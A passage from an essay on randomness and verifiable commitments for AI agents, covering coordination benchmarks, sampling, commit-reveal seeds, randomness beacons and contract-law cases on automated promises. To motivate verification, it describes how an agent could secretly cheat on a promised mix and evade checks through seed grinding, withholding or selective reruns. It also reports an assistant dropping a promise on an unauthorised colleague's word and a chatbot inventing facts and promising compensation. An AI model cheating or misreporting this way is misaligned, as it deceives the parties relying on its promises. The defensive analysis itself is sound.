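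Sampling breaks ties slowly when the model strongly prefers one option. The support agent at temperature 1 picks its favourite 76% of the time, so two copies of it choose differently in 36% of attempts. If the favourite had a probability of 99%, they would differ in only 2%. Copies that share a seed always make the same choice, whatever the temperature.

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic procedure lets identical processors connected in a ring choose a leader from among themselves. *Leader election*, a set of lecture notes by Aspnes, gives the proof in a few lines. If all the processors run the same program, begin in the same state and act in step, they all receive the same messages and move to the same next state. This repeats at every step, so when one declares itself leader, they all do. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which language models colour the points of a ring, leaves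 simple deterministic methods out of its comparison because they "provably fail in symmetric cycles".

In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh solved the problem by giving each processor its own random number generator. In each phase, every remaining processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number remaining. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue, and if there are none, all the remaining processors try again. The election takes two phases on average for two processors and only about 2.44 for a very large ring. But no such method can guarantee a result by a fixed time. Aspnes explains that if one could, its designers could write the outcomes of the random choices into the program and obtain the deterministic procedure that Angluin ruled out.

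Processors with distinct numbers don't need chance, because they can follow a rule that the highest number wins. The scheduling agents could likewise be deterministic if each read its own patient's number and followed a rule based on it. Angluin's result is therefore a stronger argument against giving agents identical inputs than against determinism. Random choice is still useful when the copies belong to strangers who haven't agreed on a numbering. It is also fairer, since under a fixed rule the same patient always gets first pick.

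Experiments with language models suggest that the problem is real but that randomness is only one of several remedies. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in computer science. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. When copies of one model played all five philosophers, acting simultaneously and without talking, they got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that chose at random got stuck in 13%. GPT-5.2's difference from this could be due to chance, but the other four models all clearly did worse than the random players. All the models ran at their providers' default temperatures, so the usual amount of sampling wasn't enough to stop the copies from making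 the same choices.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then told the Gemini copies to reach for forks at randomly varied times, and the copies never got stuck in 20 runs. But they also never got stuck when even-numbered philosophers had to reach right first and odd-numbered ones left, or when the copies could hold three rounds of discussion before acting. The even-odd rule was also much faster, producing 0.73 meals per time step against 0.28 with random timing. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports similar success without randomness, using agents that work out a division of labour from their current situation.

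In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was a copy of the same model. Several small models did well when both players had to pick the same action but came close to the worst possible result when they had to pick different ones. Randomising independently would have worked far better in the second case. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, scored near the optimum in both kinds of game. Two copies that read identical text and sample independently can't reliably choose different actions, however well they reason, so Luna must have used some difference between the copies, presumably which of them was Player 1.

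The evidence in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) is harder to interpret. In the main comparison, four agents repeatedly decided whether to draw on a resource that could serve only two. Smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, compared with 31% for agents that decide by coin toss. Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning, which makes the agents act together. But the larger models may simply have made too many requests, since four agents that each independently made a request three-quarters of the time would overload the resource in 74% of rounds. The comparison also mixes models with different personality instructions, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Their more practical finding is that reversing an agent's final decision 15% of the time kept its decisions more varied than sampling at temperature 0.7 did, because sampling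 can change the wording of the agent's reasoning without changing the decision.

### Sampling and the quality of output

Most operators sample for a more ordinary reason, which is that a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for such models, to encourage exploration and prevent loops.

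*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. It counted a response as looping if the same passage of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model. The small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

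One of their explanations is that the right next step may be harder for a model to learn than a safe repetition. Suppose that at a certain point in a proof, the training examples take the right step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones gives each of the five a probability of 14%. At temperature zero, it always restates the fact, because 30% is the highest probability, and this returns it to the same point. With sampling, it tries one of the five steps 70% of the time. That step is usually wrong, but it gets the model out of the loop.

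Pipis and colleagues regard sampling as a stopgap because it doesn't correct the faulty probabilities. At high temperatures the small models rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than the model they had learned from. In an artificial task, a change in training removed looping at temperature zero. If developers can do the same for commercial models, this reason to sample will weaken.

Some tasks still don't benefit from sampling. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 95% of 60 logic questions correctly at temperature zero and 97% at 0.6, a difference of about one question. With sampling, Llama 3.1 8B wrote chains of thought that were 15–20% longer and did slightly worse.

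Sampling can reduce accuracy when the output must be exact. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured how often nested expressions could be recovered intact after the model Phi-4 wrote them out. The success rate was 35.7% at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Success fell little on simple expressions, but it fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on the most deeply nested ones. One would expect this if a single wrong token can ruin the result. If sampling adds a 1% chance of error at each token, a 100-token output has only a 37% chance of containing no added error.

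Randomising also lets an agent make varied attempts at a task, which helps most when someone can check the results. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a working fix for a software bug, 20 independent attempts find at least one 88% of the time. A deterministic agent given the same input 20 times gets the same result every time. Independent attempts also help when nobody can check them. If each is right 60% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority answer of five attempts is right 68% of the time.

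These benefits are reasons to sample at a temperature above zero, but an agent can have them even if others can replay its runs. Twenty attempts with 20 recorded seeds are as varied as 20 attempts with secret seeds, and an agent escapes a loop just as well if its operator publishes the seed.

### How a leader can cheat on a mix

A leader that commits to a mix cannot publish its seed in advance, because the follower must not foresee the draw. This secrecy lets the leader cheat. Once the follower relies on the even mix and plays Right, the leader can play Top every time and earn 3 instead of 2.5, while the follower gets nothing. The leader would gain more by breaking a promise to play Bottom, since switching to Top raises its payoff from 2 to 3, but a single Top would expose that breach. Under the even mix, an honest leader plays Top half the time, so no single act reveals that the leader has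 cheated.

A simple rule for spotting suspicious runs can punish honest leaders and miss careful cheats. Suppose the follower stops cooperating after five Tops in a row. An honest leader tossing a fair coin will produce such a run after 62 rounds on average. A dishonest leader who knows the rule can keep repeating four Tops and a Bottom, and average 2.8 without ever triggering it. Counting the overall share of Tops would catch this pattern, but as with the purchasing agent's inspections, small deviations take a very long record to detect. Even a detected deviation may not be fraud. *Do Language Models Mix?* found that none of the models it tested reliably produced the probabilities they were told to use unless they had a tool that supplied random numbers.

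Doubt also lowers an honest leader's average payoff. Since the even mix leaves the follower indifferent, the slightest suspicion makes it play Left. The leader then averages 0.5, less than it would have got with no commitment. To keep the follower playing Right, the leader has to promise to play Top less often. Suppose the follower thinks there is a chance d that the leader will play Top regardless of its promise. If the leader promises Top with probability p, the follower expects Top with probability d + (1 − d)p, and it plays Right only if this is no more than one half. So p can be at most (0.5 − d)/(1 − d). If d is 20%, an honest leader can play Top no more than 37.5% of the time and averages 2.375. If d is 50%, it can't play Top at all and does no better than if it had simply promised to play Bottom. An honest leader therefore has its own reason to let the follower check each act against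 the draw behind it, provided that the follower learns the draw only after choosing.

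## The case for fixing the random draw in advance

An agent can use a committed seed to let others check its draws without revealing them in advance. It irreversibly fixes the seed before the decision and publishes it once secrecy no longer matters. Anyone can then recompute the draw and compare it with what the agent did. Without a committed seed, the follower in the leader-follower game can only count how often the leader plays Top.

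### How long a broken mix can go unnoticed

Suppose the leader has promised to play Top half the time, and the follower will accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest leader. Over n rounds, an honest leader plays Top 0.5n times on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5√n. An honest leader's count will be more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average about 5% of the time, so the follower should accuse the leader if the count exceeds 0.5n + 1.645 × 0.5√n.

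A leader who really plays Top 60% of the time averages 0.6n Tops, with a standard deviation of 0.49√n. To catch this leader 80% of the time, the follower needs that average to lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold:

0.6n − 0.842 × 0.49√n = 0.5n + 1.645 × 0.5√n

This gives √n = 12.35, so the follower needs about 153 rounds. The same calculation for smaller deviations gives much longer records.

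| True share of Tops | Rounds needed | Leader's extra winnings by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | 15 |
| 55% | 617 | 31 |
| 51% | about 15,450 | about 155 |

The last column assumes that the follower always plays Right, so the leader earns one more unit each time it plays Top instead of Bottom. Halving the deviation halves the gain per round but roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it, so the leader's total gain before detection roughly doubles. If the follower repeats the test on each new batch of 153 rounds, an honest leader is more likely than not to be falsely accused within 14 batches.

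No such test works for a promise that an agent carries out only once, like the two countries' lottery over the seaway. Such a test is also little help in a series of short relationships. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) describes anonymous players who can leave a partner at any time and start again with someone new. If new partners can't see a player's history, a dishonest player can cheat one after another, leaving each before they can collect 153 rounds of results and respond.

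### Sealing a choice with a hash

A cryptographic hash function can serve as a sealed envelope. It turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash. An agent can therefore publish the hash of a text now and the text itself later. Readers can then hash the text themselves, and if the result matches the published hash, they know the agent hasn't changed the text.

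The text must be hard to guess. If the leader published the hash of "Top", the follower could hash "Top" and "Bottom" and see which one matched. So the leader adds a long random number to the word, which leaves the follower with too many possibilities to try.

But sealing a choice doesn't make it random. The leader could seal "Top" in every round and open every envelope honestly. For the follower to know that the choice was random, someone other than the leader must take part in the draw.

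### Flipping a coin by telephone

Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) solves this problem for Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Bob called heads over the phone and Alice said he had lost, he couldn't check. In the simplest version of the solution, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it, from which he can't tell whether the number is odd or even. Bob guesses which it is, and Alice then reveals the number. The scrambled form prevents her from changing the number after she hears his guess.

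Blum's method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but small ones show how it works. Bob multiplies two secret primes, 7 and 11, and sends Alice the product, 77. Alice picks 9, squares it and sends Bob 4, the remainder when she divides 81 by 77. Four numbers below 77 give this remainder: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to compute, is +1 for 9 and 68 and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob can't tell which number Alice started from, so he has an even chance of guessing her symbol. The coin is heads if he guesses right.

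To cheat, Alice would have to claim she had started from 2 or 75. But anyone who knows both 9 and 2 can subtract them to get 7, which is a factor of 77, so finding the other number is as hard as factoring the product. Blum used products of 160 digits and barred lawsuits after five years, because he didn't expect the factors to stay secret for longer. Mathematicians factored a 160-digit number of this kind in 2003, so an agent whose promises last for decades would have to renew its seals.

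After Bob guesses, Alice knows how the coin landed, but Bob has, in Blum's words, "absolutely no idea" until she reveals her number. The leader needs this arrangement. Blum intended the method for any procedure in which one party must use secret random numbers but would benefit from choosing them. He also had both parties sign their messages, so that either could prove to a judge that the other had cheated.

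### A seed from both sides

With hashes, the leader and follower can run the even mix as follows.

1. The leader picks a secret 256-bit number and publishes its hash.
2. The follower picks a number at random and sends it to the leader.
3. The leader joins both numbers and the number of the round into one text and hashes it. The result is the seed. Read as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is also the draw: Top if it is below one half, and otherwise Bottom.
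4. The follower chooses Left or Right.
5. The leader plays the action that it drew.
6. The leader publishes its secret number. The follower checks it against the hash from step 1, recomputes the draw and compares it with the action.

The draw is fair if either party picks its number at random. This is easiest to see if they add the numbers instead of hashing them. In a scheme by Walsh that Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention, players submit whole numbers, and the seed is the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number. If they divide by 2, the leader plays Top when the sum is even. If the follower's number is equally likely to be odd or even, so is the sum, whatever number the leader sealed.

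The follower now needs far fewer rounds to catch a cheat. To play Top 60% of the time, the leader has to override the draw in 10% of all rounds, and each override proves a breach. The first override comes after ten rounds on average, or after 20 if the leader aims for 55%. The follower can check a promise about a single round as easily as any other. Honest leaders benefit too, because one that plays Top five times in a row can prove it was luck. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US standards agency, argues similarly that using public random numbers in audits protects auditors from being accused of rigging a selection as well as stopping them from doing it.

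Self-interested players can also have reason to follow such a procedure. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, treat Blum's coin toss as a game, in effect matching pennies with the players moving in turn. They show that it has an equilibrium in which neither player relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out. This result depends on limits to computing power, which game theory usually leaves out. A player with unlimited power could try every possible number until one matched the hash.

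### One key for many draws

An agent that makes thousands of decisions would have to seal a new number for each. With a verifiable random function, it can publish a single public key instead. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, 2022) describes this function as a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. For each input, the holder produces an output and a proof that the output is correct, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

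The purchasing agent that promised its insurer it would inspect half of all deliveries could publish its public key when the contract begins. When a delivery arrives, the agent applies the function to the delivery's number and inspects the goods if the output, read as a fraction, is below one half. Suppliers don't have the secret key, so they can't predict the result. Later the agent sends the insurer the output and the proof. It can't prove two different outputs for the same delivery, and the proofs for past deliveries don't help suppliers predict future outputs.

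These guarantees can fail if the agent makes its key dishonestly. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues studied this problem in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* because some blockchains let the participant with the lowest output add the next block and collect a reward. They found that a dishonest participant can bias the outputs of almost all known designs whose security proofs don't assume an ideal hash function.

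In one family of designs, the secret key is a list of numbers, and the holder multiplies together the numbers at the positions where the input has a 1. A cheat can set these numbers to successive powers of a single number. The output then depends only on the sum of the positions where the input has a 1. A 256-bit input has 2^256 possible values, but this sum has only 32,897, so the cheat can predict the output for an unknown input far better than it should.

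Hashing the output removes the bias if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function. Goldberg and colleagues also specify a version that checks the public key. With this check, the output is unpredictable even if a cheater generated the key, as long as the input is unpredictable. The insurer can make the input unpredictable by adding a random number to it after the agent has published its key.

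### Public random numbers

Agents can also take their random numbers from a beacon, a public service that issues new numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It signs and time-stamps each value and includes the hash of the previous one, so that not even NIST can change an old value unnoticed.

*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use such a service. The user writes a statement that names the beacon, the exact time of the value to be used, the program that will turn the value into a decision, and what happens if the beacon fails. The user publishes a hash of this statement in advance. When the value appears, the user hashes it together with the published hash to get the seed, then runs the program. Kelsey and colleagues require the program to be deterministic apart from the seed, because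 otherwise nobody could repeat the run.

Everyone learns the beacon's value at the same moment. If the follower has to choose before noon and the leader has to play the move that the noon value determines, neither needs a secret. But a security robot that guards one of two doors has to be in place before the burglar arrives, so the burglar could use the public value to work out which door is unguarded. To prevent this, the robot's owner can hash the beacon's value together with a sealed number, so that only the robot knows which door it will guard.

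Users of a beacon have to trust whoever runs it, since a dishonest operator could work out values in advance and sell them. In a conference talk, *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, Bonneau (2025) says that centralised beacons like NIST's offer "no verifiability whatsoever". Kelsey and colleagues suggest combining two beacons. Each publishes the hash of a random number that it will release with its next value, so neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's, and only one of them has to be honest. Another approach is to divide control of a single beacon, as drand has done since its launch in 2019. According to Bonneau, 20 computers run by universities and companies made up drand in March 2025, and at least 11 had to sign each value. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025) describes a third kind of beacon, which gets its numbers from quantum measurements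 instead of stretching a seed that an insider might know.

### Searching for a lucky seed

A committed seed proves little if the agent picked it alone. A leader could try out seeds on its own computer before publishing any hash. Each seed has one chance in 1,024 of giving Top in all of the first ten rounds. Among 1,000 seeds, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%.

If the leader tries a million seeds, the chance of finding one that gives 20 Tops in a row is about the same. The leader can then seal that seed and follow every draw, so every check succeeds.

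The follower's number prevents this only if it arrives after the leader has sealed its own. If the leader sees the follower's number first, it can try numbers until the combined draw is Top. Bonneau points out that if the parties add their numbers, whoever goes last can choose any result, whereas if they hash them, that party has to search for a number that gives the result it wants. With an even mix, however, the search takes only two attempts on average, so the leader still needs to seal its number first even when the parties use hashing.

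Users of a beacon can also search for a value that gives the result they want. NIST's beacon issues 1,440 values a day, and a leader that chooses among a day's values after the fact has a 76% chance of finding one that gives Top ten times in a row. Kelsey and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the statement beforehand. Failing that, they advise users to take the value issued at noon, if possible on the first of the month, and to explain any other choice.

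### Refusing to reveal

Once the leader has seen the draw, it can claim that its computer crashed and ask to start again. If the follower allows one restart, a leader that uses it whenever it draws Bottom raises its share of Tops from 50% to 75%. With unlimited restarts, it always gets Top. Blum anticipated that a party might stop when it disliked the result, and let a judge force it to finish. Agents that can't go to court can remove the incentive to stop by agreeing in advance that a leader who withdraws before acting must play Bottom, and that a leader who acts but won't reveal its number counts as having broken the promise.

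A deposit works similarly. A leader who has drawn Bottom gains half a unit on average from a new draw, because it has an even chance of giving Top, which is worth one unit more. If the leader loses a deposit of more than half a unit for each refusal, refusing is no longer worthwhile. Deposits are especially effective against someone who hopes for a rare result. Bonneau calculates that an attacker who wants an event with probability p must refuse 1/p − 1 times on average, so a prize with one chance in 1,000 would cost an average of 999 deposits.

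The penalty still has to be large enough to deter withholding. Ethereum has drawn random numbers from its participants since 2020, and a participant who withholds a contribution loses the reward for that block. Bonneau cites a 2024 analysis in which Alpturer and Weinberg found that withholding can be profitable anyway.

These penalties also apply to an honest agent whose computer crashes. The agent can guard against this by dividing its sealed number among several trustees, so that a majority of them can reconstruct it. It can also seal the number so that others can open it without its help, but only through a computation that takes longer than the follower has to choose. Bonneau links these remedies to a 1986 result by Richard Cleve, which shows that no ordinary exchange of messages can guarantee an unbiased toss when half or more of the parties may cheat. The result therefore covers any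 two parties who distrust each other. In 2025 Bonneau and three co-authors proved that a protocol can overcome this limit only by using a computation that nobody can speed up.

### Reruns and altered inputs

If a refund agent denies a certain request 10% of the time, an operator who runs the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one denial. It can then show the customer only that run, with a valid seed. To prevent this, the operator should number each request when it arrives, give the customer a signed receipt and include the number in the seed. A rerun of the same request then uses the same draw. If each log entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, as in NIST's beacon, the operator can't delete a request and enter it again without detection.

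The operator can also keep the seed and change the input or the settings. If it knows the draw, it can pick the temperature that gives the result it wants, or reword the hidden instructions until the probabilities shift enough to produce it. Calculating the seed from the input doesn't prevent this by itself, because adding a space to the input then produces a new draw, and the operator can try different spacing until it gets the result it wants.

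The remedy is to seal the customer's message, the hidden instructions, the model version and the settings before the customer sends a random number. Kelsey and colleagues similarly recommend that a beacon user's statement include the hash of the program and of every supporting file.

This is harder for an agent that takes many steps, because nobody can seal a web page the agent hasn't fetched yet. An operator who already knows the later draws can choose which pages or database records to supply. The customer could send a new random number after each input, but it is simpler to use the committed seed only for the decision the promise covers.

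Similarly, if the purchasing agent numbers the deliveries itself, it can work out which numbers will escape inspection and assign them to a favoured supplier. The insurer can stop this by requiring the agent to register each delivery first and then add the beacon's next value to the function's input.

### Revealing too early

The leader's secret number has to stay hidden until the follower has chosen, which is difficult if the leader reuses one seed. If a single seed determines the numbers for 100 rounds, revealing it after the first round also reveals the other 99 numbers, but if the leader waits until the end, the follower can't check any round before then. The leader can instead commit to 100 separate numbers at the start and reveal one after each round. A verifiable random function has the same advantage, because the leader can release its proofs one at a time.

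The follower must also choose before the reveal. A deadline is enough if the leader can see what the follower does. If the leader can't, the follower can commit to its own choice with a hash, and both can reveal their choices once both have committed.

Insider leaks are harder to prevent. An employee of the operator with access to the secret key can tell a supplier which deliveries the agent will inspect. If the draw also depends on a beacon value that is published only once the truck is at the gate, the employee can't know beforehand whether that delivery will be inspected.

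### A fair draw from the wrong probabilities

A checked seed proves what the draw was, but not that the agent used the right probabilities to turn it into an action. A leader who promised an even mix could run a program that plays Top whenever the draw is below 0.6 and still reveal a valid seed in every round, so the follower must also check the cut-off. This is easy for the even mix because the rule fits on one line and the leader can seal it along with its number.

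Verification is much harder if the draws choose a language model's tokens, because the cut-offs then come from the model's scores. To confirm that a draw of 0.70 should have produced a certain word, a verifier has to know the probabilities the model assigned at that point. Checking the seed does not confirm those probabilities, so a provider could swap in a model that chooses Top 99% of the time and still pass the seed check.

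Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by moving the draw out of the model. The model reasons about the situation and writes down the probabilities, and a short program makes the choice using the committed seed. Other parties can check the program without access to the model. If the promise specifies the odds, they can also compare those odds with the ones the model wrote down. But if the purchasing agent has promised to inspect riskier suppliers more often, and it gives one supplier a 5% chance of inspection, the insurer can't use the seed to check whether that chance should have been 50%.

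## The case for judging what the agent does, as contract law does

Most commercial promises don't mention probabilities or random seeds. A buyer who has paid for delivery by Friday has no reason to care whether the seller's agent chose its words at random, as long as the goods arrive on time. Replaying the agent's decision perfectly won't bring her the goods if they don't arrive. On this view, a promise is about what the agent does, and the process behind its actions need not be reproducible. Courts already judge people largely this way, though nobody can replay a person's decisions.

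### What an outsider can enforce

Suppose a court fines a firm F dollars with probability b if it breaks a promise and with probability k if it keeps it. Keeping the promise then lowers the firm's expected fine by (b − k)F. If a breach would save the firm $300, and the court fines 80% of firms that break their promises and 5% of firms that keep them, a $400 fine just offsets the saving. If the court can't tell a kept promise from a broken one, b equals k and no fine is large enough. This helps explain why Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider ex post verifiability close to necessary for outside enforcement.

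They count promises never to take a certain action, which they call disarmament, and promises to pay another player if a certain outcome occurs. A promise about what an agent wants doesn't qualify. If a country promised to send a negotiator who cared less about territory than its government did, its rival couldn't check the promise without knowing what the negotiator wanted.

Their example of the disputed seaway shows how much two parties can achieve without such knowledge. Each country can claim the water by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Under the agreement, each writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of answers, which may be to hold a lottery.

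| Choices (first country, second country) | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so neither country does worse in any of the four cases. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) The last row has to stay bad, or both countries would write "navy". The agreement shrinks every difference between payoffs by 40%, so a country that would have made an announcement still has the same reason to write "announce".

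An observer can check the papers, the lottery and the movements of ships without knowing how either government decided. If the governments left the choice to agents that sample, the benefit would be a little less certain. An agent might draw "announce" under the agreement when it would have drawn "navy" without it, so nobody could say that the agreement improved the outcome of this particular dispute. But if the agents' odds were the same with and without the agreement, both countries would do at least as well on average under it.

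### Trades that nobody saw

Judges have had to decide what to do when programs make promises that no human would have made. One such case was *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped making offers. As the remaining offers ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, and it bought ether for them at the best price available.

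That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program quoted about 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

All five judges accepted that programs can form a contract even if no human knows of it at the time. They disagreed about the law of mistake. A Singapore court can refuse to enforce a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side either knew, or should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 was watching, and its program had no knowledge of anything.

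The four judges in the majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known, reasoning that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has told it to do. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. They also considered anything B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades, since a trader who discovers a fault and lets the program run may be exploiting it. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this finding and upheld the contracts. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

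Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using one doesn't mean accepting every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall and nobody had shown that a reversal would harm a third party.

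The majority's method is hard to apply to a language model, and setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help. B2C2's program was deterministic, and it followed a price that Boonen had typed in himself. A language model at temperature zero still gives answers that nobody chose in advance, so a court would learn little from its developers' intentions. Mance's test works for both kinds of program. Its disadvantage is that traders can't be sure a surprising trade will stand until a court decides what a reasonable trader would have made of it.

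The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin also questions whether such an agent can form a contract. It accepts that a deterministic program can carry its user's intention to contract, but asks whether an agent that uses its own judgement to set the terms can do the same. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an agent don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise.

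### Whose statement is it?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

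The main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody tried to reproduce the answer. However, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, rather than treating the statement as a contractual promise. It inferred carelessness from the inaccurate answer and the airline's failure to explain why customers should have trusted one page over another.

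A Chinese court rejected a claim over a much larger promise. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that didn't exist. When the user objected, the app promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for just under 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reported that the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and can't make binding declarations of its own, and that the developer hadn't authorised the app to speak for the company.

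These decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to inform customers about its own tickets, whereas the Chinese developer provided a general information service and had never offered to insure its answers. Neither result depended on whether the program sampled. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, adds that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, not a product, so an error alone doesn't make the provider liable. A claimant has to show that the provider was at fault, for example because it failed to warn users or take reasonable technical precautions. Courts therefore have to examine the company's process, though not the model's.

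### The UN's model law

Legislators who want a general rule can borrow one from the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted the model law in 2024 and published it with a guide. It has no force until a state enacts it.

Under the model law, a court may not reject a contract merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute automated actions. Without such an agreement, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because the result was unexpected. Using an automated system also doesn't excuse a failure to perform a contract. Other law still determines what the responsible person owes.

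States can choose to add an article that stops one party from relying on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other didn't expect it. According to the guide, the article is mainly for non-deterministic systems but also covers programming errors in deterministic ones. Courts in a state that adopted it might rule differently in a case like Quoine's, but they would still have to decide what a firm "should have known" while its staff were asleep.

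The drafters considered a rule for establishing a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One proposal was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The drafters left the question to judges because national laws differ so much.

Work on more detailed rules continues in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the UN's model law into EU law or to issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, but the institute had not adopted them as of May 2026.

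### Forty chairs by Friday

Suppose a furniture supplier's agent promises a hotel 40 chairs by 5 p.m. on Friday for $6,000. The chairs arrive on Monday with a bill for $6,600. The hotel has had to spend $900 renting chairs for a Saturday wedding. It asks a court for the $900 and for $600 off the bill.

| What the hotel has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The supplier's agent made the promise | The message, with the supplier's digital signature |
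| The hotel accepted | Its reply and the supplier's receipt for it |
| The chairs were late | The carrier's delivery record |
| The supplier overcharged | The bill |
| The delay cost $900 | The rental bill |

The court can decide the case without running the agent again. A new run would be poor evidence even of what the agent promised. A different message might only mean that the supplier had changed the model since, and the same message would show only that the agent could have sent it. The hotel's signed copy is better evidence because it shows what the agent did send, whether or not the model has changed.

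A log that only the supplier holds is weaker evidence, since the supplier could rewrite it before the trial. Both sides should therefore keep signed copies of what they exchange. Even if the agent logged the delivery, the log can't prove that the chairs arrived, so the court also needs the carrier's record.

The log must also record changes to the promise. If someone at the hotel's front desk tells the agent on Wednesday that there is no hurry, whether this releases the supplier depends on that person's authority. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants that made promises to one member of a team and then heard from others. They held that only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator, could cancel it. When OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had no instructions on this point, it dropped the promise in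 83% of runs in which a colleague told it to.

They also had the assistants keep a ledger of their commitments. For the smaller gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to a one-paragraph policy on cancellations raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%. A log for use in court could likewise record who is entitled to the promised act, when it is due, and who has cancelled or changed it.

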